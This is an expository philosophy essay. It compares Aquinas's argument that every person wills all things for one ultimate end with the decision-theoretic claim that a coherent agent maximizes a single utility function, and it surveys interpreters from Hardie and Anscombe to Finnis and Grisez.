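# Aquinas's single ultimate end and the argument that a coherent AI maximizes one utility function

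## Ends, preferences and utility functions

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), the Italian theologian and philosopher, held that every person wills whatever he wills for the sake of one ultimate end, which he does not want for the sake of anything further. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued that any agent whose choices are coherent must act as if it maximizes one utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Both claims relate everything an agent wants to a single thing. But Aquinas's claim comes from Aristotle's ethics and Christian theology, while the claim about AI comes from decision theory, the formal study of how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires. The two traditions share few terms, although both can describe the same act.

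The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* explains Aquinas with an example from the philosopher Ralph McInerny. His character Fifi LaRue sees a poster for a Roman holiday and forms the intention to go. She has no time to sail, so she must fly, and she can get to the plane by bus or taxi. The bus would be very crowded, so she chooses the taxi. In Aquinas's terms, the holiday is her end, the flight is a means to it, and she wants the taxi for the sake of the flight.

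A decision theorist would say of the same morning only that Fifi has two options, prefers the taxi to the bus, and takes the taxi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) also opens with a choice between bus and taxi, as a mundane example of what the theory covers. The decision theorist's description leaves out what the taxi is for. "For the sake of" relates one want to another want that it depends on, whereas "prefers" only compares two options. Someone may prefer coffee to tea without wanting either for the sake of the other.

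### Aquinas on ends and the will

Aquinas set out his account of ends in the *Summa Theologiae*, his unfinished survey of theology. The First Part covers God and what proceeds from God. The Second Part covers human beings as agents with free choice and power over their own actions. Its first half opens with five "questions", or topics, on the ultimate end. Question 1, *Man's Ultimate End*, covers the ultimate end in general, and Questions 2 to 5 cover beatitude, his word for complete happiness. The other 109 questions in that half cover what leads a person to the ultimate end or away from it. Aquinas puts them later because he holds that one has to judge what leads to an end by looking at the end itself.

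Aquinas's claim that a person does everything for an end applies only to "human acts", those that proceed from a deliberate act of will, so it leaves out fidgets and reflexes. He reserves the term for these acts because human beings differ from other animals in being masters of their own acts through reason and will. If a man strokes his beard while thinking hard about something else, Aquinas counts this only as an act *of a man*. Such movements have at most "a sort of imagined end", which reason did not fix in advance.

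For Aquinas, the will is a kind of appetite, which is any tendency toward something. A stone tends downward without knowing anything, which Aquinas calls a natural appetite. An animal perceives a particular good and pursues it. Human beings can also grasp the general ideas of a good and an end, so they can direct themselves toward one thing for the sake of another. Things without reason tend toward their ends more like an arrow that an archer has aimed at a target. The will is therefore a rational appetite, because it tends toward the good but can move toward something only once reason has presented it as good.

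In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, intellect and will therefore take turns. Reason sees a trip to Rome as good, and the will wishes for it. If nothing prevents the trip, the will goes on to intend it, which means setting out to get it. Reason then takes counsel about the means, the will consents to those that would do, reason judges one of them better, and the will chooses it. Reason then commands the act, and the will uses the body to carry it out. The full sequence has as many as twelve steps. They are a logical reconstruction that someone might give if pressed to explain what she did. Aquinas does not suppose that people rehearse them, any more than speakers rehearse the rules of grammar. The sequence also doesn't force Fifi to choose the taxi. Neither the bus nor the taxi is a perfect good, so her reason can focus on what is good about either one or on what it lacks.

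Suppose a woman raises her arm to hail a taxi to the airport, where she will catch a flight to Rome. Aquinas distinguishes the order of intention from the order of execution. In the order of intention, Rome comes first, because she wants the flight, the taxi and the raised arm only as a way to get there. In the order of execution, she raises her arm first and reaches Rome last. Aquinas can therefore call an end a cause even though it does not yet exist when the action begins, because the agent already intends it and acts for its sake.

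Aquinas considers the objection that nobody is always thinking about his ultimate end. He answers that a person need not think about it constantly, just as a traveller need not think of his destination at every step. The first intention toward that end, he says, keeps its force in the person's later desires.

A holiday is not an ultimate end, because Fifi wants hers for rest or pleasure, and may want those for something further. For Aquinas the series stops at beatitude, about which he makes two distinctions. The first is between a thing and its attainment. A greedy man's end is money in one sense and having money in another. In the same way, God is the ultimate end as the thing sought, and beatitude is the attainment of that end, which for human beings lies in knowing and loving God. The second distinction is between the concept of the ultimate end and its realization, the thing in which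 a given person looks for it. According to Aquinas, everyone wants his own complete fulfilment, so everyone agrees on the concept, but people disagree about where to find it, and some look to riches and others to pleasure. He compares them to people who all enjoy sweetness, although some like the sweetness of wine best and others that of honey.

### Preference, lotteries and utility

In decision theory, an agent prefers one option to another if she considers it more desirable or more worth choosing, and she is indifferent between them if she considers each at least as desirable as the other. If her preferences rank a finite set of options in a single order from worst to best, with ties allowed, then a utility function can represent them. A function *u* represents her preferences if *u(A)* ≤ *u(B)* exactly when she considers *B* at least as desirable as *A*.

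A utility function that only ranks options can use any numbers that preserve the order. For three options, 1, 2 and 3 would do, and so would 1, 2 and 300. This becomes a problem when chance is involved, because gambles are compared by their average utility, which depends on the gaps between the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks above the first.

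To measure the gaps, the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, turned to lotteries. A lottery in this sense is any option that yields its possible outcomes with stated probabilities; nobody has to buy a ticket. The encyclopedia's example has three outcomes, holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and a person who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale:

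u(Bangkok) = (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the lottery, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the general formula is:

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

To get a number from her indifference, we have to assume that she values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which conditions on her preferences would justify that assumption.

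The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. On a scale from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Utility is like temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes but agree on which of two gaps is larger. An outcome therefore has a utility only in relation to the others on the scale. Two people's numbers can't be compared either, because the same figures could belong to someone who would love Cardiff and to someone who dislikes all three cities but dislikes Cardiff least.

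We can describe Fifi's choice of a taxi in the same way, using invented figures. Suppose she would most like to catch her plane by bus and save the taxi fare (utility 1), catching it by taxi is nearly as good (0.9), and missing it is worst (0). If the crowded bus gives her an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time and a taxi is certain to get her there, the bus has an expected utility of 0.8 and the taxi 0.9, so she takes the taxi. If the bus gave her a 95 per cent chance, its expected utility would be 0.95 and she would take it instead.

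### A utility function is not yet a goal

In the usual construction, her preferences come first, and those figures are a way of writing them down. The theory does not require that she want utility and prefer the taxi because it brings more of it. Another encyclopedia entry titled *Decision Theory* explains that a rational agent merely acts as if she maximizes expected utility, and need not see herself as doing so or even have the concept. The theory offers a standard for assessing her choices but does not specify how she arrives at them.

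Philosophers and economists disagree about how much utilities describe beyond an agent's choices. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, which takes utilities to be psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, which takes them only to represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers typically favour the mentalistic interpretation and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha thinks the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people behave, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021) departs from most philosophers by arguing, in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, that even those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should read the preferences in their models behaviourally.

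On either interpretation, a utility function differs from a goal that an agent has in mind. Two people may both rank taxi above bus above walking, one because she dislikes crowds and the other because he wants the neighbours to see him in a taxi. The same function represents both rankings and includes neither motive. A single function also doesn't imply a single goal. Fifi's 0.9 combines at least two concerns, catching the plane and keeping her money, and one number could combine more.

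Aquinas's ultimate end is supposed to explain why a person wants the other things he wants, whereas a utility function may be only a compact record of what he would choose. Aquinas says that the ultimate end moves the appetite, and that without it a person would desire nothing. It can do this unnoticed, as with the traveller on the road, so the difference doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious of anything.

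### Dominant and inclusive ends

A person's single end could be any of several sorts of thing, and the labels scholars now use for the main answers come from a twentieth-century argument about Aristotle, from whom Aquinas took much of his framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that Aristotle was looking for a highest good with three marks: it is desirable for itself, it is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake. He thought everyone would agree to call it *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness". But most of his *Nicomachean Ethics* suggests that the best life includes good action of many kinds, while the last book identifies perfect happiness with contemplation, the intellectual activity of the philosopher.

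Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, traced the trouble to a confusion between inclusive and dominant ends. An inclusive end is a comprehensive plan. A person considers his various desires, notes which matter more to him and which conflict, and aims to satisfy the important ones together as fully as he can. Happiness in this sense is a second-order aim, an aim about his other aims. A dominant end is the object of one desire that is central to a person's life. Hardie's examples of such desires are Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's dedication to the art of the novel. He thought that most people plan to some degree but that few lives are dominated by a single object.

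Hardie found both an inclusive and a dominant end in Aristotle. Aristotle suggests an inclusive end when he remarks that happiness cannot be one good among others, since adding even the smallest further good would then make it more desirable. But Hardie thought Aristotle's explicit view made the supreme end dominant, with philosophy as its object, and he considered this a mistake. The best life could not consist in gaining one object by giving up all the others, which "would be too high a price to pay even for philosophy". He added that the two kinds of end are compatible, because someone with a ruling passion may give it the largest place in an inclusive plan. An inclusive end does not by itself determine how much weight each aim should get.

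A person can want friendship or knowledge for itself and also for the sake of happiness, if happiness consists of such activities. J. L. Ackrill, an Oxford historian of philosophy, argued this in a 1974 lecture, summarized by Judson (2009) in *John Lloyd Ackrill*. He pointed out that "for the sake of" can describe how a part relates to a whole, as well as how a tool relates to a separate thing it produces. A golfer putts for the sake of playing golf, and may play golf for the sake of a good holiday, because putting is part of the game and the game is part of the holiday. Ackrill's *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1980), a reprint of the lecture, adds that people can agree that they all want *eudaimonia* while disagreeing widely about which form of life it is. This comes close to Aquinas's distinction between the concept of the ultimate end and its realization.

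Ackrill did not claim that this made Aristotle consistent. He thought that the earlier part of the *Ethics* favours a life of many activities, each valued for itself, and that the last book contradicts it. *From the Dilemmatic Problem to the Conjunctive Problem of Happiness* credits Hardie with making the choice between inclusive and dominant ends a topic of debate, but traces his question to an exchange between the Oxford philosophers H. A. Prichard and J. L. Austin a generation before. Most interpreters since have tried to show that Aristotle held one consistent view. Monists say that happiness is contemplation alone, pluralists that it also includes ethically virtuous activities, and relativists that Aristotle recognized two kinds of happiness, for people in different circumstances. No camp has persuaded the others. Interpreters of Aquinas have since divided in a similar way over whether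 his ultimate end is God alone or a whole that includes other goods.

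## Aquinas's argument that the will has one ultimate end

Aquinas needs a reason to think that a person has only one ultimate end, whether that end is God alone or a whole made up of several goods. He gives his reasons in Articles 4 to 7 of Question 1. Each article of the *Summa* answers one question. Aquinas first presents objections to his answer, then argues for it, and then replies to the objections. He argues in Article 4 that a series of ends must stop somewhere, and in Article 5 that one person cannot have several ultimate ends at the same time. He argues in Article 6 that a person wills everything for the sake of his ultimate end, and in Article 7 that all people in a sense share the same one.

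### Why a series of ends must stop

Fifi wants the taxi for the sake of the flight, the flight for the sake of Rome, and Rome for the sake of a rest. In Article 4 of *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas argues that a series like this cannot go on for ever. When things depend on one another in order, he says, taking away the first takes away all the rest. In the order of intention, the first thing is whatever first moves the appetite, and without it nobody would want anything. Since people do want things, there must be something they want without wanting it for anything further.

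Aquinas takes the premise about dependence from Aristotle's *Physics*, which argues that a series of movers needs a first mover, because each of the others moves something only when something else moves it. Aquinas thinks desire works the same way. The taxi attracts Fifi only because the flight does, and the flight attracts her only because Rome does. If everything in the series attracted her only because of the next thing, nothing in it would attract her. A circle of wants would fail for the same reason. Someone who works only to earn money, and earns money only to stay fit for work, has no reason to start doing either.

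The order of execution must also have a first member. Fifi has to begin with something she can do at once, such as raising her arm. If every means required some earlier means, she would never begin, and her deliberation would never finish.

Aquinas limits the argument to what he calls *per se* orderings, in which each member depends on another for its power to attract. He allows that a series whose members only happen to follow one another could be infinite. If Fifi decides in Rome to go on to Naples, and in Naples to go on to Palermo, she could keep adding cities for as long as she lived. But she does not want Rome for the sake of Naples, so the argument does not apply. Aquinas uses this distinction to answer the objection that I can will something, will that I will it, will that I will that, and so on without end. He replies that all these acts concern the same end, so they add nothing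 to the order of ends.

Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, also defends Aquinas's conclusion, but without comparing desire to movement. He starts from the idea that a living thing's good is the fulfilment of its natural tendencies. If fulfilling each human tendency were only a means to fulfilling a broader one, and so on forever, human beings could never fulfil their natures. He thinks this would make morality hopeless and give a finite being a kind of infinite nature. But he adds that the ultimate end might be simple or complex, and he leaves room for several ultimate tendencies.

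Aquinas's argument in Article 4 also leaves room for several ultimate ends. Suppose Fifi takes a bus to the hospital to visit a sick friend, simply out of friendship. One of her chains of reasons now has rest as its end, and another has friendship. The argument requires only that each chain end in something that moves her, so a person with many chains could have many ultimate ends.

### Anscombe's charge of fallacy

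Even if every chain of means and ends stops somewhere, different chains may stop at different ends. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, a short book on what it is to act for a reason, accused Aristotle of ignoring this possibility.

Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, illustrates the mistake with fathers and children. If James says that all fathers have a child, Bob cannot infer that there is a child whom all fathers have. Logicians call this a quantifier shift, because the quantifiers "every" and "some" have changed places. If S(c, e) means that chain c stops at end e, the two claims are:

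Every chain stops somewhere: ∀c ∃e S(c, e)

There is somewhere every chain stops: ∃e ∀c S(c, e)

The lower claim entails the upper one, but not vice versa. If some of Fifi's chains stop at rest and others at friendship, the upper claim is true of her and the lower one is false.

Anscombe accepted that some chains of reasons must occur if there is to be any intentional action. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, reads this as a weaker version of the old claim that human beings always act with some end in view. On Anscombe's account, people sometimes act for no particular reason, but if they never acted with an end in view, we would not have the concept of intentional action.

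Anscombe also gave each chain a stopping point, much as Aquinas does in Article 4. We can keep asking a person what he wants something for until he tells us what is desirable about it. After that, the question "What for?" no longer makes sense. But Anscombe denied that any one description of what is desirable compels people to want the thing, adding *bonum est multiplex* ("the good is manifold"). Aquinas agrees on this point. Horner (2000), in *The Seeds of Virtue*, cites a passage from the First Part of the *Summa* in which Aquinas uses the same word, *multiplex*, and says that the will is not bound to any one of the many kinds of good.

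Whether Aristotle fallaciously infers a single ultimate end from the fact that chains of ends stop depends on how one reads a sentence near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, reads it as saying that if we do not choose everything for the sake of something further, and if there is one end that we want for itself and for which we want everything else, then that end is the highest good. On this reading, Aristotle assumes the single end rather than inferring it, so he commits no fallacy, although he still needs to justify the assumption. Green similarly concludes that the argument is fallacious only if Aristotle derives the clause about one end from the clause about infinite regress and has no other premise to add.

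Some critics find the fallacy earlier, in the opening sentence of the *Ethics*, where Aristotle moves from the claim that every action aims at some good to the claim that the good is what all things aim at. Green answers that "the good" here means something like goodness in general, which is related to particular goods as colour is related to red. On this reading, Aristotle is not saying that all actions aim at one particular thing.

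Aquinas is easier to defend against this charge. He devotes a separate article, Article 5, to whether one person can have several ultimate ends, and he would not have needed it if he thought Article 4 had settled the matter. Any reason for moving from an end of each chain to a single end of all chains has to come from Article 5.

### Three arguments against having several ultimate ends

Aquinas begins Article 5 with an argument about what it is to want something as an ultimate end:

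1. Everything seeks its own perfection.
2. So a person wants his ultimate end as his own perfect and complete good.
3. A complete good satisfies the whole of his appetite and leaves nothing outside it for him to desire.
4. If he needed something else as well, the good he had would not be complete.
5. So he cannot want two things as though each were his complete good.

Suppose a man wants both pleasure and riches as ultimate ends. If pleasure alone would leave him with nothing more to desire, he needs riches only as a way to get pleasure. If he would still want riches for themselves, pleasure was not his complete good. He could want the pair as a single complete good, but then he would have one ultimate end with two parts. Aquinas considers the objection that many things do not conflict, so a person could have more than one of them as an ultimate end. He replies that the lack of conflict is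 not enough, because a good is not perfect if any part of the person's perfection lies outside it.

The argument is valid, but it uses "ultimate" in a stronger sense than Article 4 does. There it meant only that a person does not want the thing for the sake of anything further. Here it also means that the thing would leave him with nothing else to desire. Friendship could be ultimate in the weaker sense but not the stronger, since Fifi may want it for itself and want other things too. The argument therefore excludes two complete goods, but not two incomplete goods that a person wants for their own sakes. To exclude those, Aquinas needs to show that everyone who wants anything wants some complete good, and wants everything else for its sake. To show that everyone wants a complete good, he relies on his opening premise that everything seeks its own perfection.

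Grisez (2008), in *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, accepts that Aquinas's idea of an ultimate end implies his conclusion, but objects that this idea wrongly assumes human fulfilment can be perfect. Grisez thinks even the blessed in heaven will go on becoming more fulfilled forever, so no good could leave them with nothing more to gain. Aquinas might reply that people can want what nobody can have. But his argument requires everyone who acts to want a perfect good, and this is less obvious than that everyone wants their life to go better.

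Aquinas then compares willing to reasoning. Reasoning starts from what people know by nature, so willing must start from something they want by nature. He says nature tends to only one thing. Because willing starts from the ultimate end, the ultimate end must also be one thing.

Much depends on what counts as one thing, because Aquinas says in a later passage of the *Summa*, cited by Horner, that a human being naturally wills the good in general and also existence, life and knowledge of the truth. Horner takes these to be parts of a single ordered whole. Similarly, Finnis grants that human nature is a unity but points out that it has many capacities, each with its own object, so an end that matched it would be just as complex. The argument is also limited because whatever people want by nature must be something they all want. Since some seek riches and others pleasure, the one thing they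 all want must be much more general.

The last argument in Article 5 builds on Article 3, where Aquinas argued that an action's end determines its kind. Killing a man to preserve justice and killing him to satisfy anger are physically the same act, but they are morally different kinds of act, one virtuous and the other vicious. In Article 5 he applies the same idea to the genus, the wider class that contains all voluntary acts. If particular ends divide these acts into kinds, then an end common to all of them must put them in one genus. Everything the will can desire belongs to a single genus, and every genus has one first principle, so there is one ultimate end.

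A critic could find Anscombe's fallacy in this argument too. All voluntary acts may form one genus because in each of them someone pursues something that seems good to him. Different acts could still aim at different goods. Aquinas would answer with his premise that every genus has one first principle, but a reader who does not share his metaphysics has little reason to apply that premise to human wants. Even on his own terms, the acts may have nothing more specific in common than goodness or fulfilment.

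### Two ways to fill the gap

The philosopher Scott MacDonald defended Aquinas's account in a 1991 article, *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning*. Horner explains the defence in MacDonald's terms. A person's acts and ends form "end-trees", in which some ends serve others. A *weak* ultimate end is enough to ground one chain of ends, and a person can have several. A *strong* ultimate end grounds all of the person's chains, and there can be only one. Horner accepts that several weak ultimate ends would give each chain a point. But he argues that they would divide the person's motivation and leave it without a point as a whole, unless they were ordered to one another within a single end.

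We can see the appeal of this argument if we imagine that Fifi has one free weekend, which she can spend either resting in Rome or visiting her sick friend. If rest and friendship are separate ultimate ends, no further end could give her a reason to prefer one to the other. If she does choose for a reason, it seems that she must have some wider aim, such as living well, to which both contribute.

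But she has other ways to choose. She might care more about friendship than about rest, and not for the sake of anything else. Or she might find no decisive reason on either side and pick one. Her ends would then be less unified than Horner requires, but she could still act, and each of her chains would still end in something that moves her. Horner states the requirement as a condition on *fully rational* action. That makes it more plausible, but also narrower than Aquinas's claim, which covers everyone who acts deliberately, including people whose aims are muddled. MacDonald's distinction shows that Aquinas would commit the fallacy only if he inferred a strong ultimate end from the existence of weak ones.

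Finnis looks for the missing premise in the idea of a fully satisfactory life. Aristotle says that people choose honour, pleasure, understanding and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of *eudaimonia*, but he offers no argument that they do. Finnis thinks Aquinas suggests one. Once someone has attained a good he wanted for its own sake, it no longer makes sense to ask what he wanted it for, but it does make sense to ask whether a life with this good, or this set of goods, is fully satisfactory. According to Finnis, nobody can avoid this second question, even though nobody can describe a fully satisfactory life within our reach. Asking it shows that no single human good is enough, and gives each good a second attraction as a contribution to whatever would be enough.

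This answers Anscombe better than the regress argument could, because it applies to all of a person's chains at once. However different rest and friendship are, Fifi can ask whether both together would fully satisfy her. But she could ask this even if nothing would fully satisfy her, just as we can ask of any number whether it is the greatest, although there is no greatest number. She can also judge friendship by this standard without wanting friendship for the standard's sake. She might visit her friend without thinking about a satisfactory life and only afterwards notice that she wants other things too.

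Finnis can reply that someone who wants friendship, rest, and whatever else is good already wants the whole that these goods would make up. She wants each of them as a part of that whole, as Ackrill's golfer putts for the sake of playing golf. This gives her a single end, but only a weakly unified one, because we could describe almost anyone's desires this way, however badly they fit together. We can't predict how Fifi will spend the weekend just from knowing that she wants whatever would satisfy her completely.

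### Wanting everything for the sake of one end

In Article 6 Aquinas argues that a person with one ultimate end cannot also want things that have nothing to do with it. Whatever a person desires, he desires as something good. If he does not desire it as his perfect good, Aquinas says, he must desire it as tending toward his perfect good, because a beginning is always directed to its completion. He says this holds in both nature and craft, as when a builder lays foundations for the sake of the finished house.

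The step from "not perfect" to "tending toward the perfect" is open to doubt. Fifi might enjoy a song on the radio and want to hear the end of it without regarding it as her perfect good or as the beginning of one. Aquinas answers this when he replies to an objection about jokes and play, which seem to have no serious purpose. He agrees that play has no end outside itself, but says that it serves the player's good by being pleasant or restful, and that the player's complete good is his ultimate end. He treats the study of theoretical sciences for their own sake in much the same way. This explains how a song could belong to a person's ultimate end. But to conclude that every song must, we would already have to accept that whatever is good for someone is good as a share of his complete good.

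In his other argument in Article 6, Aquinas returns to the first mover. Lesser movers move things only because the first mover moves them, and lesser goods likewise attract a person only because of their relation to the ultimate end. He assumes that the will has only one first mover. If rest and friendship each began a chain, every lesser good would still attract a person because of its relation to some ultimate end, but not always the same one. So this argument depends on Article 5 and cannot make up for any weakness in it.

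In his last reply in this article, Aquinas gives the example of a traveller who need not think of his destination at every step. This answers the simplest objection, that people hardly ever think about their ultimate end. But someone strolling with no destination is not thinking of one either, so something else must distinguish him from the traveller. Grisez says the difference lies in the reason for which a person chooses. An end that someone does not bring to mind can still be his end if it is the real reason he acts for the nearer end that he does have in mind.

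His example is Miriam, who decided at seventeen to live for God's kingdom and later became a wife and mother for that reason. When she sets out for the grocery store, she is thinking about groceries. She wants them to make healthful meals, and she wants the meals to nourish her family and bring it closer together. She looks after her family because that is part of the role she took on for the sake of the kingdom. God's kingdom is therefore her reason for going to the store, even if she never thinks of it on the way. Another mother could buy the same groceries without having that reason.

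Miriam's end shapes her day in this way because she once decided on it. Many people have never decided what their lives are for, and the comparison with a traveller does not show that they have a destination. For them, Aquinas has to rely on his claim that the will tends by nature toward one thing. They would then have a first intention without ever having deliberately formed it, but it would be only for their own fulfilment, whatever that may turn out to be.

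### The concept, its realization and changes of end

Aquinas allows for such people in Article 7, where he distinguishes the concept of the ultimate end, which everyone shares, from its realization, which differs from person to person. He uses the distinction to explain why people live in different ways, and also to explain sin. A sinner turns away from the thing in which complete fulfilment really lies, but he still wants fulfilment and looks for it in other things.

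Aquinas thinks some realizations of the ultimate end are better than others. He compares people's ends to their tastes for wine and honey, and says that the sweetest thing without qualification is the one that most pleases a person with the best taste. In the same way, the most complete good is the one that a person with well-ordered desires would want as his ultimate end. This assumes that we can recognize well-ordered desires without first knowing what the complete good is, or at least that we can learn about both together. His claim about the shared concept requires only that everybody wants to be fulfilled.

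The distinction matters a great deal to Article 5. If Aquinas means there that nobody can have more than one *concept* of the ultimate end, he is saying little more than that everyone wants to be completely fulfilled. If he means that nobody can pursue more than one *realization* of it, he is making a bold claim about how people live. MacDonald (2001), in *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends*, takes the single end to be "something general and abstract", such as happiness or living well. Grisez objects that Aquinas's own examples are concrete. To support his answer, Aquinas cites St Paul on people who make a god of their belly, and takes them to be gluttons, whose ultimate end is the pleasures of eating. He adds that a person takes the rules for his whole life from his ultimate end. The idea of fulfilment alone could hardly supply such rules, since the glutton and the saint both have it.

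Grisez is right about what Aquinas set out to prove, but the three arguments do not all support it. The arguments from nature and from the genus of voluntary acts can establish at most that the will has one end in general. The argument from the perfect good does apply to concrete things, because a man who believes that eating will satisfy him completely cannot believe the same of riches as a separate good. But it applies only to someone with such a belief. Nothing in Article 5 rules out a man who likes both food and money and expects neither to satisfy him completely. Aquinas would say that this man is still looking for complete fulfilment, but the argument does not show that he must have settled on one thing in which to seek it.

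Article 5 also concerns only a single time, since Aquinas asks whether a person's will can be directed *simultaneously* to several things as ultimate ends. One objection he considers is that a man who has made pleasure his ultimate end was free to choose riches instead, and that he keeps this freedom after choosing, so he can now add riches as a second ultimate end. Aquinas replies that the will has no power to make opposites exist together. This reply does not rule out replacing pleasure with riches, and Aquinas believes that such changes happen. Grisez notes that, for Aquinas, a person who has taken God as his ultimate end and then commits a mortal sin thereby takes something else as his ultimate end. A person may therefore have several ultimate ends over his life, provided he has only one at a time.

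## The dominant reading: God alone as the ultimate end

In Questions 2 to 4 Aquinas asks where the glutton and the saint would really find the complete fulfilment they both want, and he answers that it is in God alone. On the dominant reading, which takes this answer literally, a person with well-ordered desires wants only God as his ultimate end. He wants friendship, health and knowledge of the world as lesser goods whose goodness depends on God.

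### Why no created good is enough

In Question 2, *The Things That Man’s Beatitude Lies In*, Aquinas rejects seven candidates before he gives his own answer. Riches cannot be the ultimate end because people want money to buy things like food and housing, which they want in order to sustain themselves. Honour is only a sign of some excellence that a person already has. Fame often rests on mistakes, and power can serve evil as well as good. Bodily health keeps a person alive, but staying alive is not a person's ultimate end, just as a captain does not sail merely to preserve his ship. Pleasure follows from having some good, so it depends on that good. Even the soul and its virtues are not enough, because the soul needs something else to complete it.

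In Article 8, Aquinas uses a single argument to rule out every created thing as the ultimate end. He starts from the premise he used in Question 1, that a perfect good leaves nothing more to desire. The object of the will is good as such, so people can want anything good, just as they can try to understand anything true. But each created thing has only a limited share of goodness, so there is always some good outside it for the will to want. Only God, the source of all goodness, leaves the will nothing more to want.

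Aquinas considers whether the universe as a whole might be enough. He replies that its goodness is also finite and that it exists for the sake of God. He also considers the objection that people cannot desire more good than they can hold. He agrees that what a person has within herself is finite. But the object she knows and loves can be infinite, much as a small eye can see a mountain.

The argument still has a gap, because the will's ability to want any good does not obviously imply that only a source of all goods could satisfy it. Someone who can enjoy any food does not stay hungry until she has eaten every kind. Aquinas has better support in his observation that people who obtain riches, or any other temporal good, soon look down on them and want something else, because having a thing shows them how inadequate it is. By contrast, he says, the more people have of the highest good, the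 more they love it.

Wang (2007), in *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God*, stresses that this observation covers all temporal goods, including the best of them. But it shows at most that such goods leave people wanting more, and perhaps nothing would satisfy them. Wang explains that Aquinas rules this out with a principle from Aristotle's philosophy of nature, that every natural desire can in principle be fulfilled. A reader who rejects the principle could accept everything Aquinas says about riches and still conclude that human desire has no end.

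### Seeing God

If God is what people seek, Aquinas still has to explain what it would be to attain him. In Question 3 of the *Summa Theologiae* he argues that it must be an act of the intellect. Wanting something is not the same as having it, or a miser would have money as soon as he wished for it. Attaining something is not the same as delighting in it either, because the miser delights in his money only after he has it. Likewise, a person first has God present to her by knowing him, and her will then rests in what she knows.

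Aquinas argues in Article 8 that this knowledge must be a vision of God's essence, which means understanding directly, with the intellect and not the eyes, what God is. His example is a man who sees an eclipse of the sun, realizes that it must have a cause, and keeps inquiring until he knows what the cause is. Similarly, people who infer from the world that it has a first cause know *that* God exists but not *what* God is, so they still have something to desire and are not yet perfectly happy. Even the blessed, who have attained beatitude and see God's essence, do not understand God as fully as God understands himself.

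Several modern interpreters accept this as Aquinas's considered view. According to Wang, a person has at any moment one deepest desire that organizes her actions, and human nature makes this a desire for a happiness that only union with God can provide. He thinks Aquinas's reasons are philosophical and do not depend on revelation. Stenberg's *Aquinas on Happiness* (2016) takes every kind of happiness to consist in doing and enjoying genuinely good activities. Perfect happiness consists in only one such activity, knowing and enjoying God, which so far surpasses the others that Aquinas treats it as different in kind. Grisez also reads Aquinas this way, based on his plain statements that human beatitude is in God alone and in no created thing, although Grisez thinks the view is false.

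### The body, friends and other goods in heaven

Aquinas accepts in Question 4 that if beatitude consists in seeing God, a person could have it without a body, possessions or friends. In the present life the intellect needs mental images, which need a bodily organ. But no image could show what God is, so a soul can see God without a body. Aquinas believes that the souls of the saints already do so while they wait for God to raise their bodies.

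Aquinas still gives the body a part in beatitude. He distinguishes what makes up the essence of a perfection from what contributes to its well-being, as beauty and a quick mind do for a human being, and he places the body in the second group. When a soul regains its body, he says, its happiness increases "not in intensity, but in extent". Budziszewski (2020), in *Question 4, Article 6*, likewise reads him as saying that the body adds to the well-being of the whole person without making the soul's happiness more intense.

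Aquinas gives friends a similar place. He says that if only one soul existed to enjoy God, it would be happy even without a neighbour to love. If there are others, love for them follows from love of God, and their company adds to the well-being of beatitude. Food and wealth do not add even that much, because they serve a kind of bodily life that the blessed no longer lead.

This seems to conflict with a definition Aquinas inherited from the Roman philosopher Boethius, who called happiness a state made perfect by the gathering together of all goods. Aquinas replies that the blessed do have all goods, because they have God, the source of whatever is good in each, and so don't need each one separately. The reply also fits Aristotle's remark that no further good could improve on happiness. If God already contains the goodness of friendship, then having a friend as well adds no goodness. But this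 might not satisfy Fifi, because she wants her sick friend to be with her, and having the source of everything good in him is not obviously the same as having him.

### Lesser goods that people want for themselves

Hardie objected that a dominant end would mean giving up every other object for one. It would at least reduce other goods to tools if they mattered only as means to that object. Fifi wants a taxi only to get to the airport, and if she were already there she would lose nothing by going without it. But Aquinas allows that a lesser good can also share in a greater one. In Question 2 he calls an imperfect good that someone delights in "a certain participation in beatitude", which may be close, remote or merely apparent. In Question 3 he adds that people naturally desire perfect beatitude and anything that resembles it.

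On the dominant reading, friendship is related to God roughly as a rehearsal is to a concert. A music lover who attends a rehearsal the day before a concert enjoys it for the music, and she hopes to hear the same music in full the next evening. She wants the bus to the hall, by contrast, only because it gets her there. The rehearsal is also not part of the concert, whereas in Ackrill's example putting is part of golf. Fifi can visit her friend purely out of friendship, because what attracts her in friendship is a limited share of the goodness that exists fully in God.

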